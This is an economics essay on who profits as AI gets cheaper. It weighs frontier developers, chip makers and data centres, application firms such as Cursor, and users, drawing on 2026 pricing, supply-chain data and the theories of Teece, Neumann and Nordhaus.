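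Anthropic's own figures suggest a smaller effect. Its *Claude Opus 5.5* reports a saving of about 40% over Opus 5 on typical workloads. Cache reads became 60% cheaper and everything else 20% cheaper, so the saving would be close to 60% if cache reads made up nearly the whole bill. A 40% saving implies that they make up at most half of it, and less than half because some of the saving comes from Opus 5.5 using fewer tokens per task. Typical workloads include much besides coding agents, so Woolf may still be right about coding agents.

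Like OpenAI, Anthropic undercut its own best model. Three weeks after Fable 5.1 came out, Opus 5.5 beat it on important tests of coding and other agent work, with input and output prices 60% lower (Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*).

### Lower costs or thinner margins

A price cut supports the commoditisation argument only if it is larger than the fall in serving costs, so that the developer earns less on each token.

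OpenAI's price cuts of 30 July are the easiest to check, because the company published some of its savings. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite the low-level software that runs on its chips, which lowered the cost of serving the model by 20%. According to company engineers quoted in Willison (2026), Sol looked for calculations that the chips could do in advance, skip, or run side by side. Sol's experiments also made token generation more than 15% more efficient. The OpenAI forum post *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna* attributes this gain to speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together.

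If the two gains combine, they lower the cost of a token by about 30%. That more than covers the 20% price cut that OpenAI made the same day to its mid-sized model, Terra, but falls far short of the 80% cut to Luna. Suppose Luna originally cost OpenAI 20 cents to serve for every dollar of sales, for a gross profit of 80 cents. After the changes, the same tokens bring in 20 cents and cost 14 cents to serve, which leaves 6 cents. OpenAI would have to sell about 13 times as many tokens to earn the same gross profit as before. If serving Luna had originally cost more than about 29 cents per dollar of sales, OpenAI would now lose money on every token.

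These calculations use incomplete figures. OpenAI doesn't say whether the savings were the same for Luna as for its larger models, and it mentions other improvements, such as better routing of requests, without giving numbers. It may also have set Luna's first price with a large margin and then decided to reduce it. Even so, lower costs alone can't easily explain an 80% cut within weeks of launch. Woolf points to a chart in OpenAI's announcement showing that, at its old price, Luna would have offered less performance per dollar than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

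For other price cuts, it is harder to tell whether the cause was lower costs or competition. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power to serve than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this, but gives no figure. OpenAI credits better inference and caching for the GPT-6 Sol and Luna prices, and told Franzen that they are permanent. Yet GPT-6 Sol's prices for input, cached input and output are the same as those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Because the two companies have different costs, this suggests that OpenAI also considered its rival's prices. The August cut to GPT-5.6 Sol looks more like a commercial decision, because AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) calls it promotional and guarantees it only until 21 November, whereas a technical saving has no end date.

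研外之意 suspects that OpenAI pays for its price cuts with investors' money, and compares it with Amazon's cloud business, which cut prices more than 100 times between 2006 and 2018 while making a profit. OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But that loss includes the cost of research and training, so OpenAI could still have earned a healthy margin on every token.

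Gross margins for each model before and after a price cut would settle the question, but developers do not publish them. The next best evidence is the price independent hosts charge for an open-weight model of similar size, which should be close to the cost of running it. But closed developers rarely disclose their models' sizes, so outsiders have to guess which open-weight model is comparable. List prices per token can also mislead, because customers are buying finished tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token prices.

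### What the argument takes for granted

Supporters of the argument assume that followers gain as much from greater efficiency as leaders do. This is plausible for published methods such as DeepSeek's, but much less so for methods a company keeps secret. 研外之意 cites a report by The Information that OpenAI found a way to halve its inference costs and hid it even from most of its staff, because other developers would soon copy it if it leaked. The story suggests that such secrets are valuable and that OpenAI does not expect them to last. Because of the performance effect, followers may also reach only the level that leaders reached a year earlier.

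They also assume that a slightly older or weaker model is good enough. Garicano and Saa-Requejo believe that for most organisations, today's best model adds little over one from six months ago. If so, a closed model would offer most customers little extra value, and its developer could charge them only a small premium. PitchBook's analysts disagree. They estimate that a typical business task costs about $2.56 with Claude Opus 4.8 and about $5.83 with the cheapest model they tested, because the cheapest model fails more often and people have to spend time fixing its mistakes.

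PitchBook's result depends heavily on how much that human time costs, but if it is roughly right, falling token prices could even strengthen the best model's position. Suppose a strong model uses $1 of tokens per task and fails 10% of the time, a weak one uses $0.10 and fails 30% of the time, and each failure costs $10 to fix. The average task costs $2 with the strong model and $3.10 with the weak one. If all token prices then fall by 90%, the costs become $1.10 and $3.01. The weak model goes from about one and a half times as expensive as the strong one to almost three times, because cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of fixing failures.

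Finally, the argument holds only if demand grows too slowly to make up for lower prices. A price elasticity of 1 would keep revenue steady, but gross profit would still fall because each extra token adds to the developer's costs. In the Luna example, gross profit recovers only if the elasticity reaches about 1.6. Woolf notes that total spending through one large AI gateway rose in 2026 even though the average price per token fell by more than half. However, a developer can still earn less gross profit when customers spend more.

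## The argument that the profit goes to chip makers and data centres

If competition keeps token prices close to cost, most of what customers spend on AI passes through the developers to their suppliers. According to the modern version of the "sell shovels" argument, those suppliers keep the profit. Nobody knows which developer will win, but all of them need advanced chips, and only a handful of companies can make those chips. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that hardware has the lock-in that models lack. Nvidia and the large cloud companies hold multi-year contracts with TSMC and the memory makers, and a newcomer could not obtain similar ones within a reasonable time. Analysts expected the four biggest cloud companies to make $665 billion in capital investments in 2026.

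### Where the supply chain is narrow

The chain begins with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Printing the newest chips requires extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. Nikon and Canon, the other two large lithography firms, never made the technology work commercially, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. A challenger would also have to reproduce ASML's network of specialised suppliers. ASML has bought some of these firms outright and owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics.

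TSMC has about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips. Its scarcest product in 2026 was N3, a family of manufacturing processes first used for smartphone and PC chips. Garicano and Saa-Requejo say AI accounted for 9% of N3 output in 2025 and is projected to account for 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. They cite the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecasts slightly lower shares of just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. AI's share is rising so fast partly because Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving their main AI chips to N3 at about the same time.

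TSMC can't quickly add N3 capacity, because it must build cleanrooms before installing machines. Chiam and colleagues expect it to fall short of demand for two years. During that time, one customer can get more wafers only if another gives some up. If smartphone makers gave up 5% of their N3 wafers in 2026, TSMC could make about 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate this market, and they are short of cleanroom space too. Each bit of high-bandwidth memory takes up about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory. By March 2026 ordinary memory had become so expensive that it earned the makers about as much as high-bandwidth memory, so they had less reason to switch more capacity to AI.

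Designing a chip is easier than manufacturing one, but Nvidia still has over 80% of the market for AI graphics processors (GPUs) and a gross margin above 70%. Part of its advantage is CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips. A company that switches to another maker's chips has to rewrite and retune code that already works. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, turned to GPUs later and has struggled to catch up.

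The last constraint is electricity. A new data centre may have to wait for the local utility to build power lines and substations. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have bought stakes in energy suppliers or signed long contracts with them, and some of this money is helping to reopen closed nuclear plants. But many companies can generate power, so the advantage of a site with a grid connection is more local and temporary than ASML's.

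The main bottleneck in the chip supply chain also shifts, so a supplier that earns large excess profits from one shortage can't count on benefiting from the next. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. A year later the packaging shortage was easing, and N3 (3-nanometre) wafers had become the main bottleneck.

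### Why suppliers ration

Nvidia and TSMC could charge more. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the two companies hold prices down to increase the use of AI, so that they can sell into a larger market later. The companies may also hold prices down for fear of losing customers. Chiam and colleagues think the shortage may lead TSMC's customers to consider Samsung and Intel, and higher prices would give those customers another reason to.

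Rationing also changes who collects the rent. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $30,000 to a cloud company that would have paid $45,000. The cloud company keeps the $15,000 difference if it can rent the chip out at the market rate. If it has already promised the chip to a developer at a low fixed price, the developer gets the difference instead. Garicano and Saa-Requejo write that the rents flow to TSMC, the memory makers and Nvidia, but also that compute is worth far more than its contract price. The second claim implies that some of the rent must go to whoever holds the contracts, which can include a closed developer that signed early.

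Memory makers have been less restrained in raising prices. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for roughly fourfold and fivefold yearly increases in early 2026.

### Fewer chips per task

Efficiency gains are awkward for this argument, because the number of chips that customers need is

chips = tasks × operations per task ÷ operations per chip

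The same work needs fewer chips if a better algorithm reduces the operations per task or a better chip performs more operations. Nvidia can charge more for a chip that does more, but it gains nothing from a better algorithm unless people use AI more.

A chip shortage delays the effect. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive said the company's advanced capacity was about three times too small, Tom's Hardware reported. If customers wanted three chips for every one available, a threefold gain in efficiency would end the shortage, provided the amount of work stayed the same. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve efficiency by roughly that much each year, so the shortage could have ended within a year even if TSMC had added no capacity. It lasted because the amount of work also grew. Some of that growth may have come from the efficiency gains, an effect known as the Jevons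 paradox.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia's $589 billion loss

Investors had to judge this in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The training cost of under $6 million that alarmed them was for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU hours for the main training run, 119,000 to teach the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final refinement. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

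The figure leaves out earlier experiments, chip purchases and the training that turned V3 into R1. Analysts estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

The reported training cost was plausible for what it covered. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model with V3's design and predicts about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek had used an efficient design well, but the computation needed to train V3 still followed the usual relationship with model size.

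V3's cost had been public for a month when R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and DeepSeek's free app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. The previous record, also Nvidia's, was about $279 billion (The Edge Singapore).

Investors doubted that technology companies needed to spend so much on AI infrastructure, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). If a small laboratory could match o1 for a few million dollars, the big American companies might have ordered far too many chips. DeepSeek had used Nvidia's own chips, so investors were not worried about a rival chip maker. The other losses fit this explanation. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reports that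 Broadcom fell by over 19% that day, TSMC by over 15% and ASML by nearly 8%. Two power companies, which do not design chips, also fell, Constellation by 20% and Vistra by more than a quarter.

Demand for chips held up. Four days after the sell-off, SemiAnalysis published *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) with the words "H100 Pricing Soaring" in its subtitle, referring to one of Nvidia's main AI chips at the time. Anyone could download R1 for free, but running it required GPUs, so a free model could create customers for firms that rent out chips. Later in 2025, Nvidia became the first public company worth $5 trillion.

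The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract had fallen to $1.70 an hour by October 2025, and most of the industry expected it to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. Instead it rose almost 40%, to $2.35, by March 2026. SemiAnalysis lists the spread of open-weight models, coding agents, and image and video generation among the causes. Investors who sold in January 2025 because they expected demand for chips to shrink were wrong, at least for the next two years. But coding agents use enormous numbers of tokens and became popular in the same period, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the new demand came from cheaper AI.

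### Rising rents and falling token prices

If compute is scarce and models are not, chip rents should rise while token prices fall. Both happened in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). The average price paid per token fell 39% in a month, while rents at smaller cloud companies rose 4.4% for the A100 (which dates from 2020), 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the B200 (a Blackwell chip).

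The token figure overstates the price cuts because it is an average weighted by use, which falls when customers move to cheaper models even if no developer changes its prices. Tencent's Hy4 Flash and a DeepSeek Flash model both gained users that month.

Rising chip rents don't necessarily reduce developers' profits. Suppose a developer rents a chip for $4 an hour and gets 10 million tokens an hour from it, at a cost of $0.40 per million. If the rent rises by 10% and better software doubles the output, the cost falls to $0.22 per million. Both the chip's owner and the developer can then earn more. Rising rents are good evidence that compute is scarce, but they don't show whether developers' margins are shrinking.

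Rental prices are also hard to measure. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 deals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks advertised prices by age of chip. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The listings change from month to month, so some of the rise for the newest group probably reflects the arrival of better chips.

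In late November there were signs that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) that SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX, which rents out computing time in its large AI data centres, had cut rents for small groups of Blackwell chips by up to about 35%, and that Anthropic would not renew its rental of some 50,000 H200s. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that American curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad may free up more supply.

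SpaceX may have been charging too much. Parekh says it cut its price from $15.50 an hour to about $11, which is still above the market rates of $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the newer B300 reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rents for the H100, H200 and B200 all rose that week, and only the B300's fell. Nvidia's shares lost more than 29% between the end of October and 20 November. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced his resignation in that period, so fears about chip demand were not the only possible cause. A few weeks of mixed prices are not enough to show that the shortage is over.

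### Customers that design their own chips

Nvidia's margin gives its largest customers a reason to replace its chips with their own. At a gross margin of 70%, a chip that sells for $30,000 costs Nvidia $9,000. Suppose a cloud company spent $600 million developing an equally good chip, then paid $15,000 for each one, including fees to a design partner. It would save $15,000 per chip and break even at 40,000 chips. Google and Amazon buy far more than that, but a small cloud company doesn't.

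Some large technology companies design their own AI chips. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are the main examples, and Microsoft and Meta also have their own. The OECD notes that customers could usually rent such chips only from the company that designed them, which limits the threat to Nvidia. That is changing for the TPU, which Anthropic and other outside customers have ordered in large numbers. CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, may also protect the company less than it used to. OpenAI has used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the low-level software on its chips, and models with this ability could make it cheaper to move code to a different chip.

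Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium depend on the same suppliers as Nvidia's chips. The latest versions of both use TSMC's N3 process and high-bandwidth memory, so Google and Amazon compete with Nvidia for the same wafers. If their chips take sales from Nvidia, its share of the profit will shrink and theirs will grow, while TSMC, ASML and the memory makers will sell about as much as before.

### Clouds and borrowed money

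Data-centre companies take more risk than chip designers. Nvidia gets paid when it delivers a chip, but the buyer has to earn the money back over several years, while newer chips come out and rental prices for chips change.

How much a data centre earns depends heavily on how long its customer commits. In October 2026 Huang said that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion to build and can bring in $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared his figures with builders' disclosures and found that only contracts of a few months bring in that much. The table gives yearly revenue per megawatt, a thousandth of a gigawatt.

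| Customer's commitment | Example | Revenue per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | CoreWeave's short contracts | about $40 million |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google (HSBC estimate) | $22–50 million |
| 3 years | IREN's recent contracts | over $20 million |
| 5 years | IREN with Nvidia | $18.2–18.7 million |
| 5 years | Nscale's average | $13.45 million |
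| 5 years | IREN with Microsoft | $9.7 million |

Construction costs, spread over five years, are $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt a year. At a rent of $40 million per megawatt a year, a data centre recovers its construction cost in about 15 months, if it can keep finding customers at that price. At $9.7 million, it may not recover that cost in five years, and its profit depends on how much rent the ageing chips bring in after that. The contracts may also differ partly because companies signed them at different times, and rents rose during 2026.

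Many smaller cloud companies accept long contracts because they need to borrow. A lender offers better terms if a customer has already agreed to pay rent for as long as the loan lasts. SemiAnalysis calculates that such projects typically earn a yearly return of 10% to 20%. Sometimes a large cloud company signs the contract, which makes the loan even safer, and then rents the capacity to an AI developer for a share of the revenue.

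Debt makes a fall in rents much more dangerous. Suppose a company builds one megawatt of capacity for $50 million and borrows $40 million at 10% interest, to repay in equal parts over five years. In the first year it owes $12 million, made up of $8 million of the loan and $4 million of interest. A rent of $18 million covers this comfortably. If the rent falls by 35%, to $11.7 million, it no longer covers the loan payments, even before the company buys electricity. A long contract protects the company only as long as the customer can pay, and many of the customers are AI developers that may be losing money.

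Amazon, Microsoft and Google can survive a bad year because their other businesses are profitable. But Nvidia shares some of the smaller companies' risk. It has invested in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips, and has promised that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell. It also rents capacity from IREN, another company that fills its data centres with Nvidia's chips. If AI developers cut their spending, Nvidia would lose chip sales and also have to pay for capacity that other customers didn't want.

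## The argument that the profit goes to applications and users

Chip makers profit from AI because compute is scarce. If models become plentiful, by the same logic the profit should go to whatever else customers need to benefit from them, such as well-kept records, software that staff already use, or people with the authority to act on the results. A firm that controls one of these and has few rivals can keep much of the saving from cheaper AI.

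Suppose a hospital will pay $100 to have an insurance claim prepared. A software company spends $40 on AI and $20 on everything else, leaving a profit of $40. The cost of the AI falls to $4. If this is the only company whose software can read the hospital's records, it can still charge about $100, and its profit rises to $76. If ten companies can read the records, competition pushes the price towards $24 and the hospital keeps most of the saving.

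### Why inventors lose to imitators

The economist David Teece used this idea in a 1986 paper to explain why so many inventors earn less from their inventions than other firms do. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, he says that who profits depends on how easily others can copy the invention, whether the industry has settled on a standard design, and who owns the "complementary assets", which are the other things a company needs to sell the invention, such as factories, distribution and repair services.

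Inventions are usually easy to copy. Competitors can often work around a patent, and secrecy helps only if a company can sell its product without revealing how it works. Firms compete mainly on design until a standard one emerges. They then compete on price, and complementary assets matter much more.

Some of these assets are generic, like the general-purpose equipment that makes running shoes, and an inventor can easily hire or buy them. Others are specialised, like a container port, which is worth little without container ships. Few companies will build one before they know the ships are coming. If an invention is easy to copy and one firm has a monopoly on a specialised asset, Teece thinks that firm could take all of the profit.

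He blames EMI's failure with the CT scanner largely on the company's lack of a service network. Hospitals needed more training and support for the scanner than for most equipment, and EMI was slow to see how much this mattered. Its better-equipped rivals, General Electric and Technicare, could also study the machine and copy its main features. By 1978, five years after the scanner reached the United States, Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare.

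Closed developers have better protection than EMI had, because customers can't take apart a model that runs on the developer's own servers. But a rival doesn't need the weights if it can train an equally good model, as DeepSeek did when R1 matched o1. The leading developers also sell increasingly similar products, and their price cuts in 2026 look like the move to price competition that Teece describes.

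Developers own some of the complementary assets. OpenAI reaches the public through its own chatbot, without depending on another company's distribution. But developers often sell to businesses through other companies. In spring 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement on selling OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell the models but no longer has to pay OpenAI 20% of the revenue, according to The Information, which found it hard to tell which side had given up more.

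If a product is easy to copy, Teece advises its inventor to buy or build the most important specialised assets. This is harder for an AI developer than it was for EMI, which could probably have solved its problem by finding one partner (he suggests Siemens). Hospitals, law firms, banks and tax offices can all use a language model, but each needs different records, expertise and support, so no developer is likely to own all of these.

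### Organisation as the bottleneck

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that most organisations lack the ability to reorganise their work around AI. To do this, an organisation needs to redesign procedures, give someone the authority to change them, and overcome staff who resist. A more intelligent model does little to help with any of this.

Their main example is a tax authority that wants to use AI to find fraud. Existing models can already compare tax returns and pick out anomalies. But the authority must give legal grounds for each decision against a taxpayer, who can then appeal. A better model would find somewhat more fraud, but the authority would still face these constraints.

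Garicano and Saa-Requejo also point to American hospitals. Under the HITECH Act, the United States spent $27 billion from 2009 onwards on digitising hospital records. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day filling in those records and about a quarter with patients. AI agents seem to be spreading slowly too. The two writers cite the Stanford AI Index 2026, which puts the deployment of agents in single-digit percentages across nearly all business functions.

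The hospital example is good evidence that organisations can take a long time to benefit from a new technology. It is much weaker evidence that adopters get the profit, since doctors had more paperwork after the hospitals adopted computers. Businesses have had similar trouble with AI. Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in it and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

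The tax example also separates intelligence from organisation too sharply. A more capable model might ease the bottleneck by writing legal justifications that hold up better on appeal, or by helping officials redesign the procedure. The bottleneck still seems real, because the model couldn't give itself the authority to issue a decision.

Even a business that reorganises well keeps the gain only if its competitors can't do the same. If every accountancy firm halves the time it needs for an audit, clients will soon expect cheaper audits.

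### Who gains downstream

Specialised application firms build products for one kind of work. Anysphere, for example, makes Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Harvey makes AI tools for lawyers. These firms know their customers' work well and can learn from how people use their products. Their weakness is that they usually buy their most important input from developers that could compete with them.

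Established software companies are more like General Electric. They hold their customers' accounts, documents or sales records, so customers may find it easier to switch on a new AI feature than to move their data to a start-up's product. However, many charge for each employee who uses the software, so they could lose revenue if AI lets customers employ fewer people.

The retired venture investor Jerry Neumann argues in Colossus' *AI Will Not Make You Rich* (2025) that ordinary businesses could gain more than either group. He compares AI to the shipping container. Malcom McLean's company, later called SeaLand, launched the first container ship in 1956. Containers had such obvious advantages that by the mid-1960s every large shipping line was entering the business. The lines built too many ships and fought a price war. McLean sold his company in 1969. Neumann can find only one other person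 who got rich from containers themselves, Daniel Ludwig, who bought shares in McLean's company at $8.50 in 1965 and sold them at $50 four years later.

Companies that shipped goods did better. Flat-packed furniture suits containers, and cheap shipping helped IKEA grow from a Scandinavian business into the world's largest furniture retailer. Walmart used the more predictable deliveries to keep less stock. Sears could buy the same cheaper goods but didn't adapt its business to them, and it declined.

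Neumann therefore recommends investing in companies that will use AI well, in fields such as health care, finance, education and professional services. He doesn't expect it to be easy to make money there either. In the most optimistic forecast he cites, AI raises world output by 7% over ten years. If all of that gain went to industries making up a third of the economy, they would grow only about 2 percentage points a year faster.

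His comparison works best if AI models are as interchangeable as container ships, but a better model can do work that a weaker one can't. Closed developers can also keep some of their methods secret for a time, whereas shipping lines could see exactly how McLean's system worked.

### Lower prices for users

Neumann expects consumers to gain the most, through cheaper medical care, education and advice. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus, offers historical support for this. Nordhaus used data on productivity and profits in American non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly as lower prices.

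In his model, an innovator at first keeps a fraction *a* of the gain, and competition then wears this share away at a rate *d* each year. If the gain to society lasts forever and *r* is the yearly rate at which we discount future money, a simplified version of the model gives

innovator's share = *a* × *r* ÷ (*r* + *d*)

Nordhaus estimated that an innovator initially captures about 7% of the gains from an innovation (*a*) and that this share shrinks by about 20% a year (*d*). With a discount rate of 9%, the innovator's overall share comes to about 2.2%. Slower imitation would raise it, but even if the innovator's advantage never faded, the share would be only about 7%.

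Neumann cites forecasts from 2023 and 2024 that AI will add between $1 trillion and $7 trillion to yearly world output within a decade. If innovators kept 2.2% of that, they would earn $22 billion to $154 billion a year, which developers would have to share with chip makers and everyone else who contributed. The four biggest cloud companies are forecast to invest $665 billion in 2026 alone, more than four times the top of that range. Unless AI proves to be worth far more than forecast or its makers keep an unusually large share, many investors will lose money.

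The 2.2% figure is an average across the economy, so it is a poor guide to what any one company can earn, as Nvidia's margins show. But it suggests that a company can develop very valuable technology without earning a large profit from it.

### Cursor's margins

Coding is a good test of whether application firms can profit, because programmers adopted AI early and spend a lot on it. Cursor grew faster than almost any software company before it, but for a long time it spent more on running its product than it earned from customers.

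| Period | Cursor's annualised revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $0.5 billion | about −30% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | $1 billion in November | −23% in the quarter ending in January |
| Spring 2026 | $2.7 billion, rising to $4 billion in May | slightly positive in April |

The figures for mid-2025 are the least certain. They come from the investment firm Foundamental, which, according to TechTrenches' *The $50 Billion Utility*, estimated that Cursor was paying Anthropic $650 million while it had $500 million in annual recurring revenue. Newcomer also reported negative margins in 2025, citing people who had seen the numbers. Most of the losses came from individual programmers who paid for a subscription and used AI very heavily. Corporate customers were much more profitable because they paid partly by use.

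The later figures come from The Information and the investment research firm Sacra. The Information also reports that some start-ups, including Cursor, count part of their inference spending as marketing, so Cursor's true margins may have been lower.

Cursor improved its margin partly by changing how it charged. In July 2025 it began charging customers by use and passing the AI developers' fees directly on to them, according to TechCrunch's *Why Cursor’s CEO believes OpenAI, Anthropic competition won’t crush his startup*. It also won more corporate business, which Sacra estimates at about 60% of revenue.

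Cursor also began to replace the closed models it had been buying. The Decoder reports that about 20 researchers built its Composer models by further training open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen on Cursor's own data. Composer 2, released in March 2026, cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*.

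This part of Cursor's story supports the commoditisation argument. An application firm with plenty of customers and useful data could adapt a free model to one kind of work and pay Anthropic less. But the savings only raised Cursor's gross margin to about zero, which left almost nothing for salaries or research. That is a poor result on billions of dollars of sales for a firm that should profit if the argument is right.

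### Developers that compete with their customers

Cursor's suppliers had become its competitors by selling their own coding tools. Anthropic has Claude Code and OpenAI has Codex, and both work directly with their developers' latest models. Ramaswamy, in *AI Coding Startups Like Cursor Have Gotten Too Rich*, warned that depending on competitors in this way could mean weak profits for coding start-ups. By mid-2026 Claude Code had $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue and 54% of the corporate coding market, according to PitchBook.

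A developer can hurt an application firm in this position without raising token prices. Suppose a programmer uses tokens each month that cost $1,000 at list price and $400 for Anthropic to produce. If Anthropic sells this programmer a $200 monthly subscription, it loses $200 a month. Cursor has to buy the tokens at list price, so it would lose $800 a month by matching the offer.

The Decoder reports that a $200 Claude Code subscription could use up to $5,000 of compute a month. Few subscribers would use that much, and Anthropic's own cost would be well below $5,000 if the estimate is based on list prices. Even so, a company that buys Anthropic's tokens would struggle to compete for the heaviest users. Cheaper compute wouldn't necessarily help that company. Qian, Mehra and Liu show in a theoretical model that downstream firms' profits can fall as compute gets cheaper.

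Neumann had predicted that if an application firm became very valuable, the developers would take its earnings, either by charging it more or by building a competing product. Teece advises inventors to own the route to the customer when others can copy their work, and developers are doing this. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, thought his company could survive by combining the best outside models with its own and building the best tool around them.

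Cursor's revenue quadrupled in the six months to May 2026, while it competed with Claude Code and Codex. But it needed far more compute to train its own frontier model, and it got that compute from SpaceX, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX obtained an option in April to buy Cursor for $60 billion. It signed a binding, all-stock agreement in June (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*), and the sale closed in August. Cursor (2026) said SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that cost less to run.

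Cursor's shareholders therefore made a lot of money from a company that had barely reached a positive gross margin. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts the price at 15 times annualised revenue and says SpaceX wanted Cursor's large record of programmers' edits, which it could use to train a better coding model. That record is a complementary asset in Teece's sense, and it was worth more to a developer than Cursor had earned from it alone. The price also reflects what SpaceX hoped to earn later, so it doesn't show that Cursor's application business was profitable.

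Anthropic may not have gained much by squeezing its customer Cursor. The commentator ethanding points out in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption* that Cursor could once switch model providers within a day, which made it a demanding customer but also a useful sales channel for every model developer. Anthropic now faces a competitor with its own models, compute and customers. Competition between the two could benefit programmers more than either company, particularly if both keep selling subscriptions at a loss.

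Coding is also an unusually easy market for AI developers to enter. Their own engineers are expert users, a programmer can often test whether the output works, and one person can start using a tool without changing how a whole organisation works. To sell fraud detection to tax authorities, a developer would need to understand each country's tax law and appeals process and persuade officials to change how they work. In such markets, an application firm or established software supplier has a better chance of keeping its customers, though it still has to compete with others that can buy the same models.

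## The argument that leading closed developers gain from efficiency

Application firms can all buy the same models, but only a few developers can train the best ones, and those developers can use efficiency gains too. A method that lets a small laboratory match last year's best model also lets a large laboratory build a better model with its existing budget. If customers pay enough extra for the better model, cheaper AI need not reduce the leading developers' profits and may even increase them.

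### A shift left and a shift up

Pilz and colleagues plot performance against training investment and show an efficiency gain as a shift of the whole curve. The access effect is the curve's shift to the left, and the performance effect is its shift upwards. These are two ways of measuring the same shift, so a gain that everyone can use always has both effects.

For example, suppose that

performance = log₁₀(efficiency × investment)

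Each tenfold increase in efficiency or investment then adds one point. The leader spends $1 billion on training and the follower spends $100 million.

| | Efficiency | Leader's performance | Follower's performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| After a tenfold gain | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| After another tenfold gain | 100 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The first gain lifts the follower to the leader's old level and the leader one point higher. The gap stays the same because efficiency cancels out:

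gap = log₁₀(leader's investment ÷ follower's investment)

This exact result depends on the logarithm, which is only an illustration. Pilz and his co-authors do not commit themselves to a particular curve.

Faster efficiency gains do shorten the time during which the leader is the only seller of a given capability. The follower reaches the leader's old level after one tenfold gain, which takes about two years if efficiency improves threefold a year but only one year if it improves tenfold. A shorter head start is bad for a leader whose customers want one particular capability, but much less of a problem if they always want the best model available.

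That head start matters most when a small improvement makes a model useful for something new. For example, early language models could not write coherent sentences, but more training compute eventually made chatbots possible. Pilz and his co-authors expect the largest investors to face little competition in such a market, or even hold a monopoly, until further gains let others in. This period may be short, since Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level.

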